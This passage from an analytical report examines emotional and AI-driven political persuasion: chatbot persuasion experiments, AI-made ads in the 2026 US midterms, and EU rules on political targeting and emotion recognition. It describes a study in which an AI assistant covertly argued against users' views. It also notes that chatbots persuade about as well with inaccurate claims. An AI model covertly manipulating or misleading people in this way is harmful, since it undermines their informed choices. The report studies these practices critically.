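A more serious problem is that the extra instructions may improve the chatbot's replies even if its data is worthless, because they make it think about the listener's state and choose a tone. In a preliminary test, judges noticed emotional adaptation in almost every reply when the chatbot had both data and instructions, but in only 15 per cent when it had instructions alone. The data therefore changed how the chatbot wrote, but this doesn't show that accurate data made it more persuasive. Wei and colleagues could have tested this by giving the chatbot the same instructions with another person's heart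 rate. If it had persuaded people just as well, the benefit would not have depended on how the listener felt.

The ratings might also be explained by a change in style. With sensing on, the chatbot asked fewer questions and made more direct assertions. If assertions are more convincing than a string of rhetorical questions, any campaign could tell its chatbot to use them, without a headset. The researchers did not test whether this difference explained the ratings. Participants also discussed a different topic in each conversation, which adds noise to a small sample.

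After participants were told that the chatbot was sensing them, ratings dropped, and sensing raised them by only 0.33 points, a difference that could be due to chance. Disclosure is a plausible cause of the drop because ratings fell suddenly at that point instead of gradually. But disclosure always came halfway through, so tiredness or boredom with the format could have contributed. The shift in opinions showed no matching drop. One participant said that even after being told about the signals, "I couldn't really tell what it was doing with it".

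The topics were everyday matters of opinion, such as whether AI tools weaken students' learning. Views on a party or a presidential candidate are usually tied to loyalties that may be harder to change.

### Emotional fit or more information

The sensing experiment is a reason to investigate emotional adaptation further, but it does not overturn the case against tailoring, because its comparison was with a weak chatbot. Without sensing, the chatbot could write only two sentences at a time and scored 2.33 out of 7. The experiments with expert humans suggest that short replies remove much of an AI's advantage. Wei and colleagues did not test whether a chatbot with access to heart rates outperforms one that is free to give all the facts it can, which a campaign would want to know.

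Another recent experiment kept the arguments the same and changed only how well they fitted the listener. Yazan and colleagues asked 407 people to decide on a budget for flood barriers in an invented city. Participants first read a recommendation from experts, then talked with an assistant based on GPT-5.4 that argued against it. With some people, the assistant explained its arguments using comparisons from their work, studies or hobbies. With some, it was warm and used praise and emojis.

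The plain assistant was the most persuasive. Tailoring or warmth alone made the assistant less persuasive, and combining them made it about as persuasive as the plain version. The tailoring was clumsy, since the assistant announced that it was basing its explanation on the person's background, and participants had no political opinions at stake. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that fitting a message to its recipient is enough to make it more convincing.

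The evidence suggests that giving people more information changes their opinions more than fitting the message to their feelings or background does. Inaccurate claims seem to persuade about as well as accurate ones, though, so this does not show that good arguments are more persuasive. Neither facts nor emotional appeals stand out as a way to get people to act. None of these studies has properly tested emotional matching, which would require varying whether the emotional appeal suits the listener while keeping the chatbot's arguments and instructions the same.

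### Whether voters would talk to a campaign's chatbot

In nearly all this research, people were paid to talk about politics. A chatbot could instead slip persuasion into conversations people are already having. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* tested this with 3,160 registered voters in three US states, who first used a specially built AI assistant for a month. For the next eight weeks, some used a version that argued against their view of a universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally.

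It rarely did. Even after the researchers added economic news stories and suggested topics to encourage such conversations, 40 per cent of these participants never saw the policy mentioned. The hidden persuasion shifted support by an estimated 1 percentage point, which could be due to chance. Other participants had a single open conversation about the same policy at the end, which shifted their support by 21 points. Chatbots can evidently be very persuasive once people discuss an issue with them, but a campaign can't count on them doing so.

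Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the US and 1,800 in the UK to name an issue that mattered to them, then imagine being contacted by a campaign that disagreed with them. They varied whether the contact would come from a person or a chatbot, and whether it was meant to inform or persuade. The persuasive version described a conversation that would adapt to the listener, so participants may have been reacting partly to the tailoring.

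The table shows how much each feature changed average answers on seven-point scales. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Outcome | Chatbot instead of a person (US / UK) | Persuading instead of informing (US / UK) |
|---|---|---|
| Willing to take part | 0.02 / −0.03 | −0.18 / −0.23* |
| Finds the contact acceptable | −0.58* / −0.55* | −0.50* / −0.57* |
| Feels their freedom is under threat | +0.19* / +0.27* | +0.87* / +0.79* |
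| Thinks worse of the organisation | +0.55* / +0.48* | +0.38* / +0.40* |

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found that people thought less of a campaign for using a chatbot but were no less willing to talk to one. A campaign could therefore get people to talk to its chatbot and still damage its reputation, including among those who only hear about the chatbot in the news. The researchers had expected an especially strong reaction to persuasion by an AI, but the penalties for using AI and for trying to persuade did not reinforce each other. However, participants were judging a description, and they might feel differently after a pleasant or irritating conversation.

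Distrust could also make the chatbot less effective. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics, and it persuaded them less when they saw it as politically biased. People would probably see a chatbot that openly works for a party as biased too.

Chatbots may still reach some people whom canvassers can't. In the British sample, the more people usually avoided political conversations, the more willing they were to talk to the chatbot relative to the human campaigner.

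## Emotional advertising in the 2026 United States midterms

Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-made ads in the November 2026 midterms, according to *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026). Many of these ads mocked an opponent or seemed meant to provoke anger. Neither the spending nor the tone shows that campaigns matched emotions to voters, because a campaign can show an AI-made ad to a whole state and can choose a frightening tone without knowing who frightens easily. Evidence of matching would have to show that a campaign gave different voters ads with different emotional appeals based on what it knew or guessed about them.

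### Who made ads with AI

The Wesleyan Media Project, a university research group that tracks political advertising, counted AI-made ads several times during the year. Its staff searched for ads with AI disclaimers, followed news reports and looked for signs of AI in the ads. The first two rows below come from the project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) and *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). The October figures come from Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026).

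| Count | AI-made ads found | Spending on them | Ads with an AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | 33 | $19.7 million | 48% |
| Early September | 164 | just under $80 million | 31% |
| Mid-October | 220 | more than $137 million | 27% |

For the 2024 election cycle, the project had found less than $50,000. A wider search may explain part of the growth during 2026, but could hardly explain an increase this large. The May report mentions only deepfakes, which show people doing or saying things they never did, while the September report mentions looking for AI visuals in general.

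Republican candidates and groups paid for 81 per cent of the ads in the October count, and Democrats for 12 per cent. Deck puts the Republican share after the election at 90 per cent. The gap may partly reflect how visibly each party used AI, since a fake video of a senator makes the news but a script drafted by a chatbot goes unnoticed outside the campaign. Still, Greenwood cites a survey of political consultants in which daily AI use was more common among Republicans than among Democrats.

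AI-made ads were a small part of the campaign. In October, the tracking firm AdImpact put total ad spending at more than $10 billion, so even the final AI-ad total of $187 million would be less than 2 per cent of it. The 220 ads in the October count ran in 34 states and cost an average of about $620,000 each to show. Spending on that scale suggests the ads were aimed at large audiences rather than written for a few people at a time. However, the project's methods would probably miss personalised messages, especially private ones.

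### Ridicule and anger

In the Republican primary for a U.S. Senate seat in Texas, state attorney general Ken Paxton ran a 40-second ad that showed the incumbent, John Cornyn, dancing the "Senate Swing" and the "Washington Waltz" with Jasmine Crockett, a Democrat (Deseret News, 2026). After winning the nomination, Paxton ran an ad in which an AI-generated version of his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, rewrites the Book of Genesis to include six genders and draws himself wearing a crown. The ad quotes remarks Talarico really made and discloses the use of AI after 20 seconds, according to *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (Dale Leal, 2026).

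Mockery was common elsewhere too. *How Political Ads Became More Bizarre Than Ever* (Rahmanan, 2026) describes a Republican-backed ad in Ohio that showed the Democrat Sherrod Brown as a party guest who would not leave and helped himself to leftover cake. The Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* (2026) found that campaigns used AI almost exclusively to attack opponents, often by showing them in embarrassing situations.

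Other ads seem to aim more at anger. The Republican Party's Senate campaign committee used an AI-generated Talarico to read out his old social media posts, including one calling radicalised white men the country's greatest domestic terrorist threat. The fake Talarico then added "So true", according to The Express Tribune (2026). Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that Republicans also used AI to place opponents beside Hillary Clinton or Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Such images rely on voter bias, but a campaign can use them without tailoring them to particular voters.

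These examples can't show how common each emotion was, because journalists tend to pick the strangest ads. The Wesleyan project's reports on AI-made ads give their sponsors, cost and disclaimers but not their emotions, although one of the project's directors, Travis Ridout, had coded the emotions in the 2004 Senate ads with Kathleen Searles. AI does not seem to have made advertising as a whole more hostile. Erika Franklin Fowler, another director, told Rahmanan that the proportion of pure attacks was similar to past elections and even a little lower.

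### Whether emotional ads persuade

David Schweidel, a marketing professor at Emory University, says attack ads that arouse fear or anger stick with voters and tend to move them more than positive ads do, according to Goizueta Business School's *Why Negative Campaign Ads Work*. Alexander Coppock, whose experiments found small average effects for campaign ads, disagrees. He told Rahmanan that ads produce "wildly different emotional reactions" but that these reactions don't correlate with how well the ads change minds.

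Coppock's evidence is more relevant to votes, because people can remember an attack without being persuaded by it. The evidence also counts against choosing ads by how much emotion they arouse in a test audience, which facial-coding firms offer to measure. It doesn't rule out a matching effect, since an ad could persuade the people it frightens and put off others, leaving no pattern in the averages.

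AI might help campaigns in a simpler way, by making it cheap to produce many ads and find a good one. In the archive that Hewitt and colleagues analysed, the average ad in 2020 races below the presidency moved vote choice by 1.2 points, and ads typically differed from the average by about half that, or 0.6 points. If effects follow a bell curve and testing identifies the best ad perfectly, the expected results are:

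| Ads made and tested | Expected effect of the best one (points) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 2.3 |

A campaign could get this benefit by showing everyone the ad that tested best, but only if it tested for persuasion. Josh Bramlett, an advertising researcher at the University of Alabama, describes campaigns testing dozens of digital versions for engagement, such as clicks and shares. If engagement is as unrelated to persuasion as Coppock found emotional reactions to be, the most engaging of 20 ads would be no more persuasive on average than one picked at random.

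Some campaigns may want engagement. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* speculates, from one mayoral campaign, that such videos are aimed less at voters than at online influencers who already support the candidate. They may then bring in donations and followers, many of whom can't vote in that race.

Candidates who use AI may also lose support. Greenwood reports that in a survey by the foundation of the consultants' trade association, 95 per cent of likely voters said it was unacceptable to make an AI video of an opponent saying something they never said. Talarico made a point of refusing to use AI in his ads. But disapproval may not cancel an ad's effect. In Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026), the philosopher Cailin O'Connor says the emotional impact can persist even when voters know an ad is synthetic.

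### The $4 million purchase to test anxiety about AI

Five days before the election, the Democratic group Tomorrow Together announced an ad campaign about AI. Curi (2026), in *Dems to test AI backlash in key House races*, described it as a $4 million test of "the power of AI anxiety on voters". The ads were to attack four House Republicans in competitive districts: Derrick Van Orden in Wisconsin, Juan Ciscomani in Arizona, Rob Bresnahan in Pennsylvania and Tom Barrett in Michigan.

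The message was that these politicians had voted to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025 all four had voted for a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on such regulation. The Senate later removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. The accusation was accurate, but the vote was on the whole bill, so it is weak evidence of what any of them thought about AI.

Tomorrow Together had commissioned polls in the four districts. Voters trusted Democrats more than Republicans to hold AI executives accountable, by 7 to 10 points, and were more worried about attempts to block state regulation than about data centres. Majorities said that candidates' positions on AI mattered to their vote. The group had an interest in the results, and the polls measured concern and trust rather than anxiety felt while watching an ad.

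The strategy resembles the use of fear that Brader's experiments suggest, but Republican viewers would have had to abandon their party rather than switch between two Democrats. Voters who were already worried about AI might have planned to vote Democratic anyway.

Curi describes choosing districts and a message, not matching ads to individuals. The group selected districts where the race was close and the incumbent had cast a vote that the group could attack.

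The purchase is a weak test even of whether the ads worked at all. Earlier research suggested that television ads gain about 6 votes per $1,000. At that rate, $4 million would gain 24,000 votes, or 6,000 per district if the group divided the money equally. In a district with 300,000 voters, that would change the winning margin by 2 points, enough to decide a close race.

An effect of that size would be very hard to see in the results. Suppose that, without these ads, the change in the margin since the last election typically varies by 4 points between competitive districts. The average of four districts would typically be off by 4 / √4 = 2 points through chance alone, which is as large as the effect the ads are supposed to have. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting that effect, the group would need to run the ads in about 32 randomly chosen districts and compare them with a much larger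 number of similar districts without the ads. So whether the four incumbents kept their seats doesn't show how powerful anxiety about AI was.

Tomorrow Together could have learned more from a randomised experiment within each district. Comparing the anxiety ad with another attack on the same incumbent would also have shown whether the choice of message mattered.

### Ads placed by the mood of an article

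The closest service to emotional matching that the industry openly sells analyzes web pages rather than people. Brian Danzis, an executive at the advertising company Seedtag, argues for it in *Forget Reach. Elections Are Won On Emotion and Relevance*, an article in the political trade magazine Campaigns & Elections. He imagines two voters reading different articles about inflation, one stressing anxiety and instability, the other recovery and growth. Software that looks only for the word "inflation" would treat the articles alike, whereas Seedtag's approach, which Danzis calls emotional alignment, would also consider the articles' mood.

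A campaign could then place a warning about prices beside the gloomy article and a promise of growth beside the hopeful one. It would not need to know who was reading, which appeals to advertisers as privacy rules make it harder to track people. But Danzis recommends combining the method with voter files, which would make it depend on personal data. A campaign would first use the files to find persuadable suburban independents, for example, then wait to show them ads until they were reading something with the right emotional framing.

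The article shows what companies offer but not whether it works. Danzis says that political decisions are emotional before they are rational, but cites no experiment comparing ads placed by mood with the same ads placed elsewhere. The article also doesn't name a campaign that has used the method, and its complaint that many still hesitate to do so suggests the practice was not yet routine.

The benefit is probably small. Software often mislabels a text's emotion, and even when the label is right, the reader may not share the article's mood. Bad economic news, for example, can please someone who hopes the government will lose.

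A campaign could test whether matching ads to the mood of articles helps by randomly showing a fear ad or a hope ad beside both gloomy and upbeat articles. Suppose the fear ad gained 2 points beside gloomy articles and 1 point beside upbeat ones, while the hope ad gained 1.5 points beside either. If both kinds of article had equal numbers of readers, showing everyone the same ad would gain 1.5 points with either ad. Showing the fear ad beside gloomy articles and the hope ad beside upbeat ones would gain 1.75 points, or 0.25 more. This would not prove that readers' mood caused the difference, because people who choose gloomy articles may differ in other ways, but the campaign would benefit either way.

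Campaigns also used AI chatbots to send voters candidates' talking points in private text messages, according to Deseret News. Schneier on Security's *AI and the Future of American Politics* (2025) describes strategists using AI to learn in more detail what different voters think. Both uses could help a campaign tailor its messages, but neither source shows a campaign choosing an emotion to suit a particular voter.

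### What the results can show about AI-made ads

The $187 million total measures spending, not votes gained. Comparing the results of candidates with and without AI-made ads would be misleading, because most of the ads came from one party. Suppose every Republican loses 3 points and every Democrat gains 3 in a national swing, and 90 per cent of the candidates using AI-made ads are Republicans. Even if the ads have no effect, the candidates using them will lose an average of 2.4 points (0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 3). If the swing favoured Republicans instead, the same ineffective ads would appear to work.

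Paxton might have won his primary without the dancing video, so his win is weak evidence that the video worked. Trump's 2016 victory proved little about Cambridge Analytica for the same reason.

A fair test of what AI adds would randomly assign viewers to watch an AI-made ad, a conventionally filmed ad with the same script, or an unrelated video. Researchers would have to vary the tone separately to find out whether ridicule works better than anger.

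### Federal and state rules

No federal law required campaigns to disclose AI in their ads. Democrats wanted to change that if they won control of Congress, according to Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026). Greenwood counts 30 states that required some kind of disclaimer. By 2024, Michigan required labels only on deceptive uses of AI, while Florida required them on all uses, according to Marketplace (2024). In Texas, where several of the best-known ads ran, a disclosure bill passed the state House but stalled in the Senate, The Texas Tribune (2026) reports.

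Campaigns have a reason to leave out labels where they are optional: Marketplace reported research suggesting that a label can hurt the candidate who paid for the ad. In the Wesleyan project's September count, 69 per cent of AI-made ads had no disclaimer, and those ads accounted for 78 per cent of the spending.

These disclosure rules depend on how a campaign made an ad, not on which emotion it arouses or who sees it. A campaign would not need an AI label for a frightening ad filmed with actors, even if it showed the ad only to people it believed were anxious. The European Union, by contrast, also restricts how campaigns use personal data to target voters.

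## The European Union's limits on political targeting and emotion recognition

The European Union restricts some methods of emotional political persuasion, but it does not ban emotional appeals in politics or tailoring them to voters. Regulation 2024/900 limits the use of personal data to decide who sees an online political ad. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, limits software that manipulates people or infers their emotions. Together they would rule out most of what Cambridge Analytica sold, but a campaign could still place frightening ads beside frightening news. Meta and Google responded to Regulation 2024/900 by leaving the EU's political ad market, which lawmakers did not intend and which is probably the regulation's biggest effect so far.

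### Labels, notices and consent

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900 on the transparency and targeting of political advertising* (2024) has applied in full since 10 October 2025. The legal scholar Max van Drunen notes that it contains the first definition of political advertising in EU law. The definition covers ads by or for political actors, such as parties and candidates, and ads by anyone else that are designed and likely to influence an election, a referendum or a law. A charity's ad about a climate bill can therefore count.

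Publishers must label every political ad, online or offline, with its sponsor and any election or law it concerns. The label must also show whether anyone used personal data to target the ad. It leads to a longer transparency notice, which gives the amount spent, whether the money came from inside the EU and how long the ad will run. For a targeted ad, people must also be able to find out which groups the sponsor wanted to reach, what kinds of personal data it used and whether an AI system helped with the targeting. A publisher that cannot complete the notice must withdraw the ad.

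Stricter rules apply online. The regulation defines targeting as using personal data to show an ad only to particular people, or to exclude them. It treats automated ad delivery in the same way, for example when a platform's algorithm uses personal data to increase an ad's reach. Both are legal only under three conditions:

1. The organisation in charge of the data collected it from the person concerned.
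2. That person explicitly agreed to its use for political advertising, separately from any other consent.
3. The technique does not involve profiling with special categories of data.

Profiling is the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. The special categories of personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, are racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, health, sex life, sexual orientation, genetic data, and biometric data used to identify someone.

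The ban on profiling with these categories applies even with consent, so a socialist cannot agree to let a platform use her politics to choose her ads. People who refuse consent to the use of other data must get an equivalent version of the service without political advertising. Parties can still send newsletters to members and subscribers, but this exemption does not let them use personal data to choose different messages for different readers.

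Aleksandr Kogan's data on his quiz-takers' friends would have failed the first two conditions, because he neither collected it from the friends nor asked their permission. Using it to predict the friends' politics would have failed the third.

The regulation doesn't restrict the content of ads, so a party can show a frightening ad to a whole country if it labels the ad properly. The targeting rules don't cover letters sent by post or canvassers who use voter lists, although general privacy law does.

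### Whether an inferred emotion is sensitive data

Emotions are not among the special categories, so a label such as "cheerful" probably isn't covered. But an emotion about something political often reveals an opinion. The regulation's preamble explains that the ban includes sensitive traits inferred from ordinary data, whether or not the inference is true and whatever the category is called. A campaign could not escape the ban by renaming "opponents of immigration" as "anxious about change". On that reading, the likely answers are:

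| Label the software gives a voter | Special-category data? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cheerful this evening | Probably not | Reveals nothing on the list |
| Angry about asylum policy | Yes | Reveals a political opinion |
| Shows signs of depression | Yes | Concerns health |
| Anxious, so probably conservative | Yes | A guess about politics counts even if it is wrong |

A program that works out someone's mood from everything they post will process their posts about politics, religion and illness. A regulator might treat that as profiling using special categories of personal data, even if the program outputs only the word "cheerful".

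A harmless mood label could also fail the first condition, because people give a platform their posts but software infers their moods. The preamble distinguishes between data collected directly from people and observed or inferred data. A strict reading would rule out inferred moods altogether, while a looser one would require only that the posts came from the person.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, was still drafting guidelines on these rules in June 2026. In a discussion paper, the EDPB (2026) asked how the market distinguishes "permissible personalisation" from "prohibited profiling". Participants at a March 2026 event replied that the boundary was unclear, according to its *Report on stakeholder event on processing of personal data* (2026). Several warned that interests, behaviour and other indirect signs can reveal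 sensitive traits. Others said that political targeting increasingly relied on inferring personality traits from how people write or what they buy, a method similar to the one Zarouali and colleagues used in their experiments.

### When the AI Act bans manipulation

The AI Act's ban on harmful manipulation has applied since 2 February 2025. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain that four conditions must all hold:

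1. Someone markets, supplies or uses an AI system.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide differently.
4. The result causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means. But they show how the Commission would approach a case.

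Emotional tailoring could meet the second condition. The Commission's examples of manipulative techniques include an AI system that uses someone's personal data or vulnerabilities to tailor highly persuasive messages. The Commission also describes secretly inferring consumers' emotions to offer them more expensive products when they are most likely to buy as manipulation. A campaign that secretly detected fear and then showed a frightening ad would be doing something similar.

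It would be harder to prove that the ad had distorted anyone's behaviour. The Commission wants to see a substantial impact, but experiments with personality-matched ads found small effects. A chatbot that persuades people with false claims would be an easier case, because the guidelines treat false or misleading information as a possible deceptive technique. They make some allowance for accidental factual errors, except by AI systems deployed in sensitive contexts such as elections.

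The requirement of significant harm is probably the biggest obstacle to applying the ban. The Commission lists physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and voting for a party because of a frightening ad is not obviously any of these. Under the guidelines, harm to individuals can combine with wider harm to society, and the number of people affected matters, but the effects on individuals must be material and significant in every case. A campaign could therefore tip a close election by slightly influencing a million voters, without harming any one of them enough to break the ban.

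The AI Act separately bans harmful systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities, but only those due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, so an anxious personality doesn't qualify. The Commission says the general ban on manipulation might cover other vulnerabilities, but the same four conditions would then apply.

### Emotion recognition at work, at school and elsewhere

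The AI Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, which includes data on a person's face, voice, gait, heartbeat and way of typing. Its preamble expresses "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of such systems. The evidence that Barrett and colleagues reviewed supports those concerns, and the Commission's guidelines cite their review.

Yet the Act bans emotion recognition only in workplaces and education, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. The Commission's explanation for this limit is the imbalance of power in those settings, where employees and students may find it hard to refuse. For example, the ban stops a call centre from using voice software to track its employees' anger, but not its customers'. Doubts about accuracy would apply to both groups, which suggests they were not the main reason for the ban.

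Elsewhere, emotion recognition counts as high-risk. Companies will be able to sell and use it, but developers will have to manage its risks, document how it works, test its accuracy and make human oversight possible. The EU postponed the start of these rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Since 2 August 2026, however, anyone using emotion recognition has had to tell the people exposed to it.

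The high-risk list also includes AI systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or how people vote. This should cover a chatbot that a campaign builds to win votes. The list leaves out systems whose output voters do not encounter directly, such as tools for organising a campaign's logistics. These rules also start in December 2027, too late to apply to France's presidential election that spring.

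The European Commission considers written text to be outside the emotion-recognition ban because the words someone writes are not biometric data. It does count the way someone types as biometric data, so software that infers anger from typing rhythm is emotion recognition, while software that infers it from the words is not. The distinction protects people from having their bodies monitored, but it has little to do with which method reveals more about them, since an angry post may show emotion much more clearly than a frown.

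### Sorting voters by the mood of their posts

Regulation 2024/900 would stop the most obvious ways for a campaign to show a reassuring ad to people whose recent posts sound anxious and an angry ad to people whose posts sound angry. The campaign could not simply collect public posts, because making a post public does not count as consent. It also could not buy mood scores from a data broker, because it would not have collected the data directly from the voters.

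A social media platform would have a better chance, since its users give it their posts directly. It would need their explicit consent to use the posts for political ads, and it could not use moods that revealed their politics or health. Lawmakers seem to have had this kind of service in mind. In the preamble, they warn about ads timed for moments when people would be "sensitive to a certain kind of information or a message". This resembles the service described in the leaked Facebook document about insecure teenagers.

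The AI Act adds little protection here. Its emotion-recognition rules do not apply to text, and its high-risk entry on elections may not apply if voters see only the ad, not the mood score. The remaining gap in the regulation is narrow, however, because it includes only people who have agreed to the use of their data and whose moods reveal nothing sensitive. Few people are likely to agree, and the matching effect would have to be large to make targeting them worthwhile.

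### A billboard that reads faces

A billboard could choose which ad to show passers-by based on their faces. This would probably count as targeting, so the campaign would need explicit consent from everyone whose face it used, which is impractical on a busy street. But the consent rules cover only online advertising, and the regulation's list of definitions does not include "online", so it is unclear whether a screen connected to the internet qualifies.

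A billboard could also show everyone the same ad and record their reactions, as the one in Mexico City did. This is not targeting, because people's faces do not affect who sees the ad. The campaign would still need a legal basis under the GDPR to process images of identifiable people. However, the GDPR's special protection for biometric data applies only when the data is used to identify someone, so it probably would not cover reading a smile.

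The Commission gives "intelligent billboards" as an example of emotion recognition that the AI Act's ban does not cover. The Act's high-risk rules will apply to these billboards from December 2027, and their operators must already tell passers-by about the emotion recognition.

In the EU, the Mexican billboard's location might have brought it under the ban on emotion recognition in the workplace. The Commission interprets "workplace" broadly enough to include shops, stadiums and museums, though it makes an exception for systems that pick up employees' emotions only incidentally. The billboard stood in the lobby of an office building, where many of the people passing were presumably on their way to work, so its operator might have had trouble relying on that exception.

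The EU's AI Act bans systems that use biometric data, such as facial images, to infer an individual's political opinions. One of the European Commission's examples is an AI system that infers political opinions from social media photos in order to send people targeted political messages. The ban does not cover inferring emotions, so a campaign may still scan faces for signs of fear.

### An ad placed beside angry news

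The two laws have the least effect on Seedtag's method of placing ads according to the mood of an article. Regulation 2024/900 defines targeting and ad delivery by their use of personal data, so placing an ad based only on the words on a page counts as neither. The ad still needs a label and a transparency notice, but these do not have to include the fact that the campaign chose the page for its angry tone.

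The AI Act's emotion-recognition rules do not apply either, because the software analyses an article, not a person's body. The high-risk entry on elections might apply to a system built for political ads, but its developer could argue that voters see only the ad and never the system's output.

Even this method raises some doubts. A website normally needs a visitor's IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, to deliver anything. Some participants at the EDPB's event thought advertisers could use IP addresses to deliver ads and perhaps to estimate rough location. Others warned that linking the addresses to places or traits could get around the consent rules. Participants also disagreed about some forms of advertising based on a page's content. Adding voter files, as Seedtag's Brian Danzis recommends, would clearly make the consent rules apply.

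| Technique | Regulation 2024/900 | AI Act's rules on emotion and elections | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting voters by the mood of their posts | Needs separate consent; illegal if the mood reveals politics or health | Text is not emotion recognition; election entry uncertain | Using neutral moods of people who agreed |
| Billboard that reads faces | Needs consent if faces decide the ad and the screen counts as online | People must be told; high-risk rules from December 2027 | Measuring reactions to one ad shown to everyone |
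| Ad beside angry news | Label and notice only | Not emotion recognition; election entry uncertain | Almost all of it |

The manipulation ban could in principle apply to any of the three, but only with proof of significant harm.

The gap for political ads placed beside angry news is easier to defend than it looks. Placing them requires no data about the reader, which removes most of the privacy objection, and newspapers have long sold advertising space next to particular kinds of story. The remaining objection is that the campaign takes advantage of the reader's mood, which neither law prohibits in itself.

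### Meta and Google leave the market

Meta's *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025) announced in July that the company would stop selling such ads in the EU because of "unworkable requirements" and legal uncertainty. The ban took effect on 6 October, four days before the EU's political advertising regulation applied in full. Candidates and other users can still post about politics without paying. Who Targets Me's *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU's political ad regulation* (2026) recounts that Google left the market too.

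Participants told the EDPB that many smaller platforms and publishers had also cut back on political ads or stopped selling them. They blamed an unclear definition of political advertising and the cost of asking for consent, for which no widely available tool existed. Some added that it was often difficult or impossible to separate the data used for political ads from other data.

The regulation allows platforms to keep running political ads. They can show labelled ads without using personal data or asking for consent, and some companies do rely on untargeted delivery. But Meta would have had to give up the automated audience selection that makes its ads attractive to buyers. Its word "unworkable" therefore seems to describe a business decision as well as a technical problem.

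The ban on Meta's platforms did not stop every political ad. Who Targets Me, which tracks online political advertising, found that a few hundred ads mentioning three German parties had run in the months before September 2026. They reached few people, and official campaigns placed very few of them.

The EU is building a public archive of online political ads. A pilot version opened on 12 October 2026, according to the European Commission's *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*. The Brussels Times' *New EU political ad repository targets transparency after regulation takes effect* (2026) reports that publishers can use it voluntarily for now. The archive records who paid for an ad, how much they spent and whether anyone used personal data to target it. The regulation requires the finished archive to keep ads for seven years after they last ran, which would prevent the disappearing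 "dark posts" that make the 2016 Trump campaign so hard to study. However, it will have far fewer ads to store because Meta and Google no longer run political ads in the EU.

On 4 November, Commissioner Michael McGrath met companies and other interested groups to review early experience with the law. The meeting's aims included making the rules clearer and compliance easier, according to the European Commission's *Implementation dialogue on the application of the Political Advertising Regulation* (2026).

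### Whether the withdrawal helped the AfD

Who Targets Me argues that the loss of online ads helped Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right party. Parties and other political actors in Germany spent about €14 million on online ads in the three months before the February 2025 federal election. The AfD accounted for only 2.75 per cent of the spending on the major platforms. The Greens spent about ten times as much, and the centre-right CDU and centre-left SPD each spent about five times as much. By the state election in Saxony-Anhalt in September 2026, every party's digital ad spending was effectively zero, so the AfD's rivals had lost much more advertising than the AfD had.

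The organisation's second point is that social media feeds still favour emotionally charged posts, and that parties posting such messages about immigration, crime and national decline do well there without paying. In its view, the EU removed the labelled, traceable part of online campaigning but not the emotive part.

The AfD's rivals did have more to lose, judging by the spending figures, but those figures don't measure how many votes the ads had been winning. Saxony-Anhalt has roughly 3 per cent of Germany's voters, so its share of the €14 million would be about €420,000. The highest estimate from the US study of Facebook and Instagram ads was 30 net votes per $1,000. Treating a euro as a dollar, that gives at most 12,600 votes, or about 1 per cent of the just over one million people who voted there in 2021. Even this assumes that every ad worked against the AfD, when many would have been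 competing with one another.

One per cent could still matter to a small party close to the 5 per cent it needs to enter the state parliament, but it could not explain much of the AfD's support. The party doubled its national vote share to 20.8 per cent in February 2025, when its rivals could still buy all the ads they wanted. Who Targets Me accepts that online advertising did not decide the Saxony-Anhalt election and says only that its disappearance "probably helped shape the result".

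The argument about feeds is stronger, because Regulation 2024/900 was not designed to change how platforms rank ordinary posts. The Digital Services Act does require the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks that their recommendation systems create for society, but there is reason to doubt how well it works. The European Commission's *Study on “Online advertising at the crossroads of different regulatory frameworks”* (2026) found that the Act had not yet made clear whether large platforms' measures stop their advertising systems from causing harm. The study covered advertising in general, not feeds, but outsiders trying to check a feed will probably face a similar lack of information.

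### The case for the law

Supporters of the regulation can argue that it has benefits even if targeted ads have little effect on votes. People may reasonably object to a party using their religion or health to choose which ads they see, and requiring their consent directly addresses that objection.

The labels also let voters see who is paying to influence them. The Civil Liberties Union for Europe's *Feedback on the draft Commission Guidance* (2025) calls effective transparency vital for citizens to recognise political messages and understand their origins. One speaker at the EDPB's event objected that transparency does not undo the effects of microtargeting, and experiments with pop-up warnings also found that they gave little protection. But even if the person who sees the ad ignores the notice, a journalist or a rival party can use it to discover that a campaign is promising different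 things to different groups.

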